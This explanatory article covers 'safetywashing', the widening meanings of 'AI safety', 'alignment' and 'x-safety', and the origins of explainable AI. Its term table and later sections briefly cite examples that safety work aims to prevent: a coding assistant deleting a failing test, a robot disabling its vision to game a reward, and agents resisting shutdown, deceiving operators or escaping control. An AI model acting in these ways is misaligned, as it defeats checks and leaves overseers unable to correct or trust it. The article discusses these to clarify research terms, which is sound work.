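# Safetywashing and the confusion of AI safety with general AI and explainable-AI work

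## What safetywashing means and the terms it involves

Safetywashing is the practice of presenting a product, project or result as contributing more to AI safety than it does, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing harm from AI systems, though people in the field disagree about which harms count. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", an older term for misleading environmental claims. Safetywashing can refer to companies that advertise their concern for safety and to researchers who describe ordinary work on making AI systems more powerful as work on making them safer.

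### The comparison with greenwashing

Adam Scholl proposed the term in *Safetywashing* (2022), a short post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. He began with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. By his account, Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements that feature it. Scholl took this claim from a book hostile to Chevron and warned in a footnote that it might be misleading, although he had confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist.

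Scholl's other example was the hotel bathroom sign that asks guests to reuse their towels. He guessed that these signs help the environment a little, and he was sure that some of the people who put them up care about it. But he suspected that hotels would care less about wasted water if utilities were cheaper, and that Chevron would care less about butterflies if environmental regulation cost it less. Greenwashing in this sense can bring a real benefit while misleading people about its size or the motives behind it.

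Scholl expected the same thing to happen in AI because the field of alignment, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, was growing. Each year brought more money, attention and people who wanted to help, which increased the reward for looking helpful. *Safetywashing* (2024), a later paper on safety tests that shares his title, describes two such incentives. Companies want to appear responsible, and researchers want grants from funders who care about safety.

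Scholl thought some of this had already begun. A company he did not name had recently launched with the aim of training transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to use every API in the world. An API is the interface through which one program gives instructions to another, so a model that could use all of them could book flights, move money or operate machinery. The company described its plan as the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the argument, the work would help with alignment because it would involve collecting feedback about what people prefer, and because it would let AI systems act more easily in the physical world, which people often want them to do.

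Both points have some merit. A developer does need to know what users want before it can build a system that does it. But the same project would give a model control over a great many outside systems, and a company with no interest in safety would have had strong commercial reasons to pursue it. Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good to the prospects for safe AI. He added that he had not spoken to anyone at the company, knew its plans only from its website and might be missing something. His example therefore illustrates a plausible case of safetywashing but is weak evidence of how common such cases were in 2022.

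Another LessWrong user doubted that the API argument could fool a smart person who examined it. The user thought greenwashing and safetywashing work mostly on people who pay little attention or have their own reasons to accept the claim. The user also thought the claim could still succeed as a signal of group membership. A company that talks about safety sides with the people who care about it, and a weak argument does not hurt the company unless someone objects, which few people have time to do for every minor AI company.

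Scholl had searched for the word "safetywashing" before he posted and found little. A commenter under his post, however, recalled hearing it often in 2018 among people who worked on AI ethics, mostly on Twitter and perhaps on Slack. This is one person's memory of conversations that left few traces, but it is plausible because the word is an easy variation on "greenwashing". If the memory is right, the word was used by people probably concerned mainly with the behavior of existing systems before it spread to people concerned mainly with human extinction, and the two groups may have used it to make different complaints.

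The analogy occurred independently to at least one other writer. *Beware safety-washing*, a post of January 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeared after its author had drafted it and only then noticed Scholl's. It describes safetywashing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when this is not the case. It also lists forms that the practice might take:

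- A company picks whichever approach to safety is convenient and concentrates on that.
- It says "safety" when it means other qualities that the public wants from AI, such as freedom from bias and hateful language.
- It sets up a safety team and features the team in the media, but gives it little power.
- It promotes the idea that concerns about AI safety are crazy.

The last of these does not fit the definition well, since a company that ridicules safety concerns is not claiming to have met them. The other three are ways of getting credit for safety with little effort. The post then describes the damage: people lose track of what matters, take jobs at companies whose work they would otherwise avoid, and relax too early. Companies also lose a reason to do the harder work, because the label already brings them the approval they would get for doing it.

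### The dispute over intent

"Misleading" can describe a lie or an honest mistake, and people who use the word "safetywashing" disagree about whether it covers both.

Those who reserve "safetywashing" for deception argue that a company greenwashes because it wants good publicity, so the motive is part of what the word means, and accidental safetywashing would be a contradiction in terms. They also object to the broader use because accusing a researcher of safetywashing attacks that person's character, when it is usually simpler to suppose that the researcher is wrong about what will make AI safer. A critic who thinks so can call the research bad without alleging a warped motive, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

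The reply is that conscious scheming is rare even in the notorious cases. A statistician employed by a tobacco company to study the safety of cigarettes probably found a way to see the work as honest. Salary, reputation and colleagues' opinions can bias people's judgement without their noticing, and the sums at stake in AI are very large. A definition of safetywashing that required proof of intent would miss most of the behaviour the word is meant to describe.

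Scholl's position was closer to the second. He wrote that the most central examples of greenwashing involve deception, but he also allowed for the hotel manager who means well. One commenter on his post described being a sincere case. The commenter had left a well-paid job to become a policy trainee in the European Parliament, and came to think that the real aim had been to do something that looked like a contribution to AI safety. The commenter called the explanation of how the work would lead to safer AI strained at best, and added that most of the people they met in AI policy seemed to be making a similar mistake. Another reader disagreed, arguing that policy work often has large indirect effects and that better cooperation between countries and companies would make AI development more prudent. The commenter's account therefore does not settle whether the work was useless.

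A researcher may publish a training method that mostly makes models more powerful and sincerely believe that it is a safety technique. A foundation that reads the paper and pays for more of the same has spent its safety budget on something else, just as it would have if the researcher had been lying. The definition leaves out intent mainly because the claim misleads outsiders either way, and they can often check whether a claim overstates the work even when they cannot find out what the researcher believed. The word still sounds like an accusation of dishonesty, however, so anyone who applies it to sincere people ought to say that they are sincere.

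### Whether safety can be measured like emissions

A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* raised a different difficulty. Anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions or at how a farm treats its animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so an observer cannot objectively say that an AI company is "doing it wrong". The commenter feared that people would use the new word as a bludgeon against anyone who favoured a different approach.

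The example came from the post's own list, which counts talk of unbiased and inoffensive AI as a possible form of safetywashing. The commenter considered such work highly relevant to safety, because a developer who wants harmless systems in the future has good reason to learn how to make today's systems harmless. The commenter also described a researcher with the commenter's own views, who believes that AI could cause many deaths through faulty weapons or medical diagnosis but finds the arguments about human extinction flimsy. This researcher works on the dangers of existing systems and accurately calls the work AI safety, so an accusation of safetywashing would be unjust.

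The post accepted the worry and answered it by distinguishing three people who might do identical work on sexist outputs. The first treats it as practice for preventing a catastrophe. The second cares about sexism for its own sake. The third finds AI safety too hard, works on sexism because it is more tractable, and calls the work "safety" because the public is asking for safety. According to the post, the third is the one likely to cause confusion and perhaps harm. All three might produce the same software, so the difference has to lie in what they tell other people about it.

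The author also doubted that people know the right answers on climate and animal welfare as well as the objection assumes. Research on greenwashing partly supports this doubt. In *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing*, Kubinec and Mahajan (2025) needed human coders, large language models and a statistical model that combined their judgements to identify greenwashing among 11 million social and political advertisements on Meta's platforms. They found that the label covers diverse actors and components. Measuring a company's emissions is easier than deciding whether its advertisement misleads. Still, greenwashing researchers can compare the advertisement with a figure in tonnes of carbon dioxide, while AI safety has no such unit.

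The objection rules out any verdict that depends on the critic's own theory of how to make AI safe, but critics can still check a claim against its own terms. If a company promises to withhold a model until it has passed certain tests, anyone with the release date and the test results can see whether the company kept its promise, whatever they think of the tests. If a paper reports progress on a safety test, other researchers can check whether every more powerful model makes the same progress without any safety work. If a developer says that explanations help users catch a system's mistakes, an experimenter can count the mistakes that users catch with and without the explanations. These checks work only on claims specific enough to fail them, so they cannot be applied to a company's general statement that it takes safety seriously.

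### Neighbouring terms

Ethics washing and AI washing are similar terms for different practices. Ethics washing means showing concern for ethical principles in general, including fairness and privacy, without acting on them. One reader of *Beware safety-washing* regarded safetywashing as a special case of it. AI washing means exaggerating how much AI a product contains or how well it works. According to *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026), greenwashing appeals to environmental virtue, while AI washing uses the prestige of AI to suggest innovation. The distinction matters in practice because regulators have pursued companies more often for AI washing than for claims about safety from catastrophe.

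The table gives the other terms on which the argument depends, each with an example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Research and practice aimed at preventing harm from AI systems | Testers ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, and its developer trains it to refuse |
| Alignment | Making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend | Engineers train a coding assistant to repair a faulty program instead of deleting the test that exposes the fault |
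| Capabilities | What a model can do in general, such as knowledge, reasoning and coding | A new model solves mathematics problems that defeated its predecessor |
| Existential risk (x-risk) | A risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future | An AI system takes control of essential institutions, and people can never regain it |
| Existential safety (x-safety) | Work aimed at reducing existential risk from AI | Researchers test whether a model would resist an attempt to shut it down |
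| Explainable AI (XAI) | Methods that make an AI system's outputs understandable to people | A bank's software tells an applicant that a missed payment counted most against the loan |
| Interpretability | The study of how a model computes its outputs | Researchers trace which parts of a language model carry out an addition |

The boundaries between these terms are less clear than a table makes them look. Existential safety is part of AI safety, and whether the nerve agent test belongs to it depends on how many deaths one thinks an attacker with AI assistance could cause. Alignment and safety overlap but are not the same, since a model that faithfully serves a user with murderous aims is aligned with that user and dangerous to everyone else. Some authors use "alignment" only for the existential case. A commenter under Scholl's post found the word slippery for a related reason, because developers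 can sometimes improve a model's alignment without clearly reducing existential risk.

Explainable AI and interpretability are closely related, but their research communities are partly separate. Work on explainable AI usually starts with a person who needs a decision explained, such as a loan applicant or a doctor. Interpretability starts with the computation inside the model, and its findings may be meaningful only to specialists. An explanation could satisfy the applicant but misdescribe what the software did, and the applicant might have no use for a correct description of the computation.

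### Two confusions

The first confusion is between safety work and general capability work. The API company is an example, as is any paper that counts a model's better knowledge or reasoning as a gain in safety. The two are hard to separate because a more capable model often does behave better in some respects, such as misunderstanding fewer instructions and making fewer factual errors. *Safetywashing* therefore asks for "differential" progress, meaning improvement in safety beyond what rising capabilities would have brought anyway. A commenter on Scholl's post recommended that researchers who claim to reduce existential risk fill in a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, to show that they are doing more than advancing capabilities. Researchers have data on whether existing tests can detect the difference.

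The second confusion is between existential safety and explainable AI. In a comment on the same post, Andrew Critch urged people to say "existential safety" or "x-safety" more often, so that readers would not mistake a claim about loan software or offensive language for a claim about extinction. But "x-safety" resembles "XAI", where the X stands for "explainable". The work can look similar too, because some researchers study the inside of models to prevent a catastrophe, using methods that would look familiar to someone who explains loan decisions. The phrase "understanding AI systems for safety" could describe either kind of work.

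## How the meaning of "AI safety" widened

Both confusions are easier to make because "AI safety" means different things to different groups, and the number of meanings has grown. The evidence for this growth is research papers, policy documents and the recollections of people in the field, which show how people used the phrase at a given date. They are poor evidence of why the usage changed, because writers who widen a term seldom record their reasons, and participants who give reasons years later may be guessing about their colleagues.

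### Krueger's history of the label

David Krueger gives a participant's account in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026). He was a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute and has long belonged to the community that fears AI could cause human extinction. In his view, that community adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 to make its concern respectable. The name grouped extinction with everyday failures, such as crashes by self-driving cars. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), a widely cited list of research problems.

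Krueger thinks the effort partly succeeded, but it also brought in people who did not share the original concern. Yarin Gal, the institute's other research director, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher. By then some people were using "existential safety" to counter the dilution of "AI safety". Others spoke of "short-term" and "long-term" safety. Krueger disliked these terms because "short-term" lumped car crashes together with fairness and transparency, though almost entirely separate fields studied these problems, and "long-term" implied that extinction was a distant problem.

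"Alignment" was another attempt at a specific name, and Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes how its meaning widened too. It first meant making an AI system share its users' goals so fully that they could safely hand over control to it. When the language model GPT-3 came out, it could continue text but did not follow instructions, so a user who wanted a translation had to write out a few translated words and let the model extend the list. Alignment techniques turned such models into products anyone could use, and many researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want. A model can fail at that simply because it lacks the skill, so the new meaning mixed a system's goals with its abilities. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* makes the point more harshly, describing the work as building a product that people will pay for.

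According to Krueger, the confusions over "alignment" all make the situation look better than it is. When a company calls a model aligned, it usually means that its staff have the impression that the model is aligned. Showing that this impression is correct is a separate problem, which Krueger calls assurance and considers unsolved. People also treat alignment as all or nothing, although every current model sometimes misbehaves, and they assume methods that work on today's models will work on much more capable ones. Krueger thinks the danger is great, so he has reason to notice errors that hide it, but readers can check for themselves whether a company has offered evidence that its model is aligned.

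Krueger writes that the Trump administration and technology interests have tied the word "safety" to "wokeness" and used the association to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He thinks early safety work on language models made this easier by focusing on racial and gender bias.

### What the original papers confirm

*Concrete Problems* fits Krueger's description in most respects. Amodei and colleagues defined their subject as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design, and illustrated it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because doing so lets it move faster. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision. While experimenting with ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper mentions public discussion of superintelligent agents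 but sets it aside, arguing that such extreme scenarios are unnecessary and can make discussion speculative and imprecise.

That reason is compatible with a wish for legitimacy, but a careful engineer with no such wish might also give it. The paper also shows that the widening was limited in 2016. It supports work on privacy, security, fairness and economic effects but treats them as separate subjects, so bias and surveillance must have come under the label in some other way. It also says that people already often called accident risk "AI safety" in public discussions, so the phrase was in use before the paper appeared.

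Four years later, Critch and Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed extinction from AI at length. This fits the claim that safety researchers had learned to present their work in terms of smaller problems, though Krueger is a source for both claims.

The dates for when "alignment" came into use come mostly from people who used the term early. A history in the LessWrong discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?* traces it to "the value alignment problem", a phrase in a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on extinction risk, put "aligning" in the title of a research agenda the same year, according to *When was the term AI alignment coined?*. Rob Bensinger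 recalled in that thread that Russell had suggested the word to MIRI. Another participant asked Russell in person and reported that he denied coining it. By November 2016, *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”* (Christiano, 2016) was using the three terms for successively narrower problems.

The labels "safety" and "alignment" spread at about the same time, as Krueger also says, so "alignment" did not begin as a remedy for a decade of confusion about "safety". "Alignment" became common later, after a newsletter and an online forum took the name in 2018. Krueger's dates hold up well, but his explanation of why people chose "safety" rests on his own testimony, and he presents it as his view.

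### Concept creep

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) explains the widening without attributing a strategy to anyone. It takes the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that concepts related to harm tend to expand. Vertical creep happens when people apply a concept to milder cases, and horizontal creep when they apply it to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. Later writers applied the word to unrepeated or unintentional acts, which is vertical creep, and to adults at work and messages online, which is horizontal creep.

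To show that "safety" has changed in the same way, Fearnley and Habli compare its current use with an earlier meaning from safety science, the discipline behind the standards for safety-critical electronics in cars and industry. In safety science, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and each industry decides how much risk is acceptable. Only harm to human health, property or the environment counts, and harm to health means chiefly bodily injury and serious psychological damage such as trauma. Fearnley and Habli chose this definition because engineers already apply it, it is clear enough to measure a change against, and many writers treat AI safety as an extension of safety science.

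By this measure, "safety" has crept horizontally to cover systemic injustice, such as hiring software that disadvantages one race or sex, or fabricated news that weakens trust in elections. Fearnley and Habli quote an official description of the UK institute's work that lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination among "safety-relevant properties". They also quote the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which asked the government in 2023 to adopt an expansive definition. They count existential risk as horizontal creep too. They regard it as a new kind of harm, not just a very large number of deaths, because it includes the loss of people's power to shape their own future.

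Vertical creep has lowered the threshold for what counts as harm to health. Safety researchers now propose testing whether chatbots make their users anxious, lonely or dependent, and some safety tests for language models cover offensive language and sexual content. Most of these effects are less severe than the injuries safety engineers traditionally counted.

Fearnley and Habli attribute much of the change to the technology. A nuclear plant is a largely closed system that can fail in fairly well-understood ways. A chatbot talks to large numbers of people about anything they like and adapts its replies to each of them, so it can cause harms that the older definition didn't need to cover.

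Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in the expansion. People who assess risk are more likely to consider how different harms interact, including harms that arise from the way people use a system. Developers also have to specify which harm they mean when they write a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use), because readers can no longer assume that "harm" means physical injury. The costs include disputes over what belongs in the field and a concept too broad to be useful in practice. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is good on balance.

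The paper gives stronger evidence that broad uses of "AI safety" exist than that the meaning changed gradually. It relies on selected quotations and does not count how often people used each meaning from year to year. The baseline also comes from a different field, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, so part of the contrast is between engineers and AI researchers rather than between earlier and later AI researchers.

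### Which meaning came first

Fearnley and Habli treat protection from injury and damage as the original meaning of safety and extinction as a later addition, whereas Krueger treats extinction as the original core of AI safety and car crashes as the addition. The two accounts are compatible because Fearnley and Habli start from the word "safety" in engineering, while Krueger starts from the phrase "AI safety" in a small community that borrowed the word.

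Others support Krueger's order of events. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2024) reported that for most of the previous decade a small group had used the phrase for largely theoretical catastrophes, while people who studied bias or surveillance saw themselves as working in other fields. But Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told him that academic researchers and technology companies had always defined safety broadly, and that the UK institute was trying to narrow it. Fearnley and Habli, by contrast, use the same institute as an example of a broad definition. Either description could be fair, because an organization can concentrate on the most advanced systems and still list discrimination among the things it will examine.

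People disagree even more about why the phrase was broadened. Krueger thinks people worried about extinction did it to gain acceptance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent member of that group, told Albergotti he guessed that bias researchers were broadening it to kill off work on preventing extinction. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, blamed people preoccupied with diversity who are good at navigating bureaucracies. The papers and policy documents are consistent with any of these explanations, or with all of them being partly true.

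### The case for a broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that the field often uses a narrower idea, limited to catastrophe or to the methods of safety engineering.

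Their definition still excludes some work, such as research on who may legitimately exercise power through AI, which is not mainly about harm. It may also exclude explanations that help a person challenge an automated decision, since these may not reduce future harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge definitions by whether they explain what unites the field and whether they help reduce harm. On the first test, they point out that the field's central techniques have no special connection with catastrophe. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text it learned from. A definition confined to extinction would separate research on the two outputs and hide their common cause.

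For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. One ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent, another considers only future catastrophes, and the third accepts only engineering methods. The last two will ignore some useful projects and experts. In the community that considers only catastrophes, two papers could report similar experiments on an existing model, and only the one that claimed relevance to future systems would count as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a narrow definition makes safetywashing easier, because a developer can talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

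Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the objection that work on catastrophe would lose priority. They answer that such work would still come first if it prevented the most harm, although they suspect that it would not. This answer depends on a broadly defined field ranking its projects by merit, but a definition only determines which projects can compete for money and attention. They also note that technical work is easier to do and assess on existing systems. Funders might therefore favor modest, measurable improvements over work on a rare disaster, even when the work on the disaster mattered more.

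In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh support the broad view by counting published research. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed papers, for combinations of AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on November 1, 2023, and yielded 2,666 papers after they removed duplicates. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to a very particular domain, which left 383.

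Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system fails because its data contain errors or unusual cases. Next was lack of monitoring, a category that includes work on explainable AI. The least common was undesirable behavior, such as an agent tampering with its own reward or resisting correction, and this category includes the few papers that directly discuss extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older engineering practice and that its association with extinction is misleading. They also fear that this association drives away researchers who care about safety but doubt the predictions of catastrophe.

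The review shows that there is a large peer-reviewed literature on ordinary failures. It is weaker evidence of what "AI safety" means, because its search for "robust" would find papers on noisy data even if they never used the term "AI safety". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also left out most preprints and all discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Much of the writing about extinction appears there, so a count that included those forums could produce a very different order.

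### The case for a narrow definition

Albergotti compares AI safety with the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. Nobody expects it to also prevent discrimination, retrain workers who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. These are worthwhile aims, but they need different expertise, and no single agency could pursue them all. He thinks the people who try to keep criminals from building biological weapons probably should not also decide whether an image generator reflects ethnic diversity.

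Yudkowsky made a similar point about names, arguing that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' lending software fair are different projects. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risk, recommended that people name their specific concern, such as "deepfakes". John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, also objected, though he is not one of the people mainly concerned with extinction. In a comment that Fearnley and Habli quote, he complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that its declaration had stretched safety to include human rights, development goals and "pretty much all values under the sun".

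Albergotti also makes a political argument. Hardly anyone favors biological weapons, but people disagree sharply about which speech a company should suppress. If "safety" covers both preventing such weapons and suppressing speech, people who oppose the suppression may turn against the work on weapons too. Krueger's account suggests that this has since happened.

The argument about expertise is strongest for agencies and teams, which need a limited job. It is weaker for research, because hate speech and bomb instructions have a common cause, which gives researchers good reason to work together. A laboratory could study both outputs with the same methods and still report them under separate names. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want more integration than that, including an end to separate "ethics" and "safety" teams at AI companies. Much of what the two sides want could still coexist, since researchers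 can cooperate without using the same word for every result.

Each side also says the other's definition helps safetywashers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that a narrow definition lets companies ignore present harms. Fearnley and Habli warn that a broad one can let companies pass off general improvements as safety, a concern they take from the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. Both could be right, since a company can choose whichever definition suits its evidence.

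### Safety on online platforms

Part of the confusion may be accidental. Before chatbots were popular, companies that ran social networks and video sites already had "trust and safety" teams, which dealt with material such as pornography and racist abuse. When technology companies released systems that could generate text and pictures, the same concerns applied to what the systems produced. Albergotti, citing Wired, reports that Google moved most of an AI ethics group into its trust and safety team. A "safety" employee at such a company might never have encountered the argument about extinction, and might be using the word as colleagues had for years.

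This history helps explain why "safety" became a target. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, and advocates of AI safety worried that the incident would discredit their cause. Someone at a meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI told Albergotti of a fear that "safety" would become synonymous with what conservatives call "woke AI".

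### From safety to security

The British and American governments each founded an AI safety institute in 2023 and dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February. The British government said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security and said the center would evaluate commercial systems and promote American innovation.

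The British decision went against the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 advice to define safety broadly enough to reflect the variety of harms AI was already causing. Krueger, without naming either institute, attributes "some rebranding as 'AI security'" to the political attacks on safety. The official reasons are consistent with that explanation, but also with a genuine wish for the kind of narrower job Albergotti recommended.

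*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. The paper illustrates the difference with a message sent over an unreliable connection. A checksum, a short number calculated from the message, lets the recipient detect accidental errors. It doesn't protect against an attacker, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. For that, the sender and recipient need a code that depends on a secret key.

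A self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but insecure if a hacker can take control of it. A medical system can protect its data well and still give bad advice to some groups of patients. Safety and security also affect each other, since a hacker who takes over the car can make it crash.

By these definitions, an AI system that escapes its operators' control because its goals are wrong is a safety failure, since nobody has attacked it. Yet it resembles a security problem, because the system may work against the people trying to contain it. A model that readily explains how to make a poison is also hard to classify. The user means harm, but the model does what the user asks and no one has broken into it. The British government's use of "security" covers such help with weapons and crime, which makes it closer to national security than to the technical definition. The new name removed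 bias from the institute's stated focus, but "security", like "safety", has more than one meaning.

### How a true claim can mislead

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a chatbot with 1,000 prompts designed to provoke slurs and insults. The old version gives offensive replies to 80 prompts, and the new version to 8. The developer announces that the new version is 90 percent safer. The figure is correct for that test if "safer" means less likely to offend.

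A legislator who worries about losing control of AI reads the announcement and concludes that the danger has fallen. But the test did not measure whether the model would deceive its operators or resist shutdown. If the new version is also better at planning and writing software, that danger may have grown. The developer has not lied, and its staff may never have thought about loss of control.

The mistake can go the other way. Another developer finds that its model gives no useful help with making a biological weapon, and calls the model safe. A parent reads this and lets a lonely teenager confide in the chatbot every night, although nobody has tested how months of such conversations affect one.

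Either developer could prevent the misunderstanding by naming the harm. The first could say that the new version gave offensive replies to 8 of 1,000 provocative prompts, down from 80, and that the test did not cover loss of control. Andrew Critch has proposed saying "x-safety" when the subject is extinction, which would put the harm in the name.

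## Whether "x-safety" can be told apart from explainable AI

Readers can tell which harm "x-safety" refers to only if they know that "x" means "existential". Others could confuse it with "XAI" by mixing up the words, ideas, researchers or official documents, and some of these mistakes are more likely than others.

### Critch's reasons

Critch says he spent about five years urging people to say "AI x-risk" and "AI x-safety" instead of "long-term AI risk" and "long-term AI safety". Like Krueger, he thought "long-term" made extinction sound like something people could put off. He also objected to plain "AI safety" because it let speakers avoid saying whether they meant extinction. He called it a "glomarization", after the Glomar response, in which a government agency neither confirms nor denies that something exists.

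In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch gave a simpler motive: he cares whether the human species survives and wanted to write about that. He also argued that the unqualified phrase "AI safety" is a bait and switch for everyone, because people who come to hear about self-driving cars get a talk about extinction, and vice versa.

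Critch also wanted a name that people could accept without joining a movement. Many people who worry about extinction from AI belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, or believe in longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Critch thought almost anyone could support the survival of humanity without either, but "long-term safety" could easily sound like a branch of longtermism.

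He did not expect the abbreviation to work for every audience, and suggested "large-scale risk" for people who know neither "x" nor "existential". "X-safety" was therefore a name for people who already knew the subject, so people who don't are the most likely to confuse it with explainable AI.

### How "existential safety" spread

Critch and Krueger use the full term, "existential safety", in the title of their 2020 agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which examines 29 directions for technical research. The agenda separates existential safety from ordinary safety but also connects them. Critch and Krueger judged that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's existence, but that solving those systems' safety problems could help later if the solutions also worked on more powerful systems. Solutions that failed on more powerful systems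 could create a false sense of security. Problems of fairness, accountability and transparency, which often involve no physical danger, could also become existential safety problems once AI had enough influence over the world.

The agenda uses "existential" for human extinction only. Critch and Krueger chose extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. They left out futures in which people survive but civilization stagnates forever. Later the same year, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) rated existing fields of research by how much they might reduce existential risk. Critch's later definitions, which a former colleague collected in *Andrew Critch on Ai Existential Safety* (2021), are wider and cover any risk to humanity that is morally comparable to extinction or worse. A permanent dictatorship ruling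 through AI might count under the later definition, but it falls outside the agenda. "Existential safety" therefore had two meanings within a year, though both cover far fewer outcomes than "AI safety" does.

Other people adopted the term. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blog post by a listener to the podcast, praised Critch for separating existential safety from safety in general. Krueger used "x-safety" in his 2021 doctoral thesis, where he wrote that "AI alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" and was more specific to x-safety. The Future of Life Institute has since offered fellowships in "AI existential safety" to doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a book chapter, applies the term to earlier work, dating the start of formal research on AI existential safety to the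 2000s.

*Beware safety-washing* recommended the term "existential safety" to reduce confusion. The commenter who had feared that "safetywashing" would be used to attack people liked the suggestion. If people say "existential safety" when they mean preventing extinction, that commenter can keep calling work on existing systems "AI safety".

However, the new name has not replaced the old one. Krueger reports that people now use "AI safety" as shorthand for "AI x-safety", although "AI safety" also covers a larger set of concerns. He uses "AI x-safety" to avoid the ambiguity.

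### Where "XAI" comes from

The term "XAI" began with a military training game. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) described Full Spectrum Command, in which a US Army officer commands about 120 simulated soldiers. The game's AI splits the officer's orders into smaller and smaller tasks until each soldier has one. If the order is to clear a building, the AI might send one squad to guard the outside and others to search it room by room. An officer who watches a single soldier may not see how the soldier's movements follow from the order.

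After each mission, the officer can replay it, click on a soldier and choose questions about what the platoon was doing. Van Lent and colleagues thought that without such explanations, officers might conclude that their orders had no effect, or blame the AI for failures their own orders caused. They took the idea partly from Mycin, a medical program of the 1970s. Developers of such programs had found that doctors would not accept a computer's diagnosis on faith, so they made the programs show how each diagnosis was reached.

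The abbreviation "XAI" became popular through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) write that the agency planned its program in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, and that its goal was to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems. Gunning's slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), list what such a user wants to know: why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

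DARPA proposed three strategies for its explainable AI program. One was to train neural networks to learn features that people can recognize. Another was to use models simple enough to read, such as a short series of yes-or-no questions. The last was to leave a complicated model unchanged and fit a simpler one to its inputs and outputs. According to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), most of the program's work explained individual decisions after deep learning models had made them.

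Suppose a bank's model scores a loan applicant at 42 out of 100, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50. An explanation program changes one detail of the application at a time and runs the model again. Raising the applicant's income by 10% raises the score to 44, changing the address leaves it at 42, and removing one missed payment raises it to 55. The program reports that the missed payment counted most. This is true for this applicant, but income might matter more for someone else. The report also describes only how the score changes and doesn't trace the computation that produced it.

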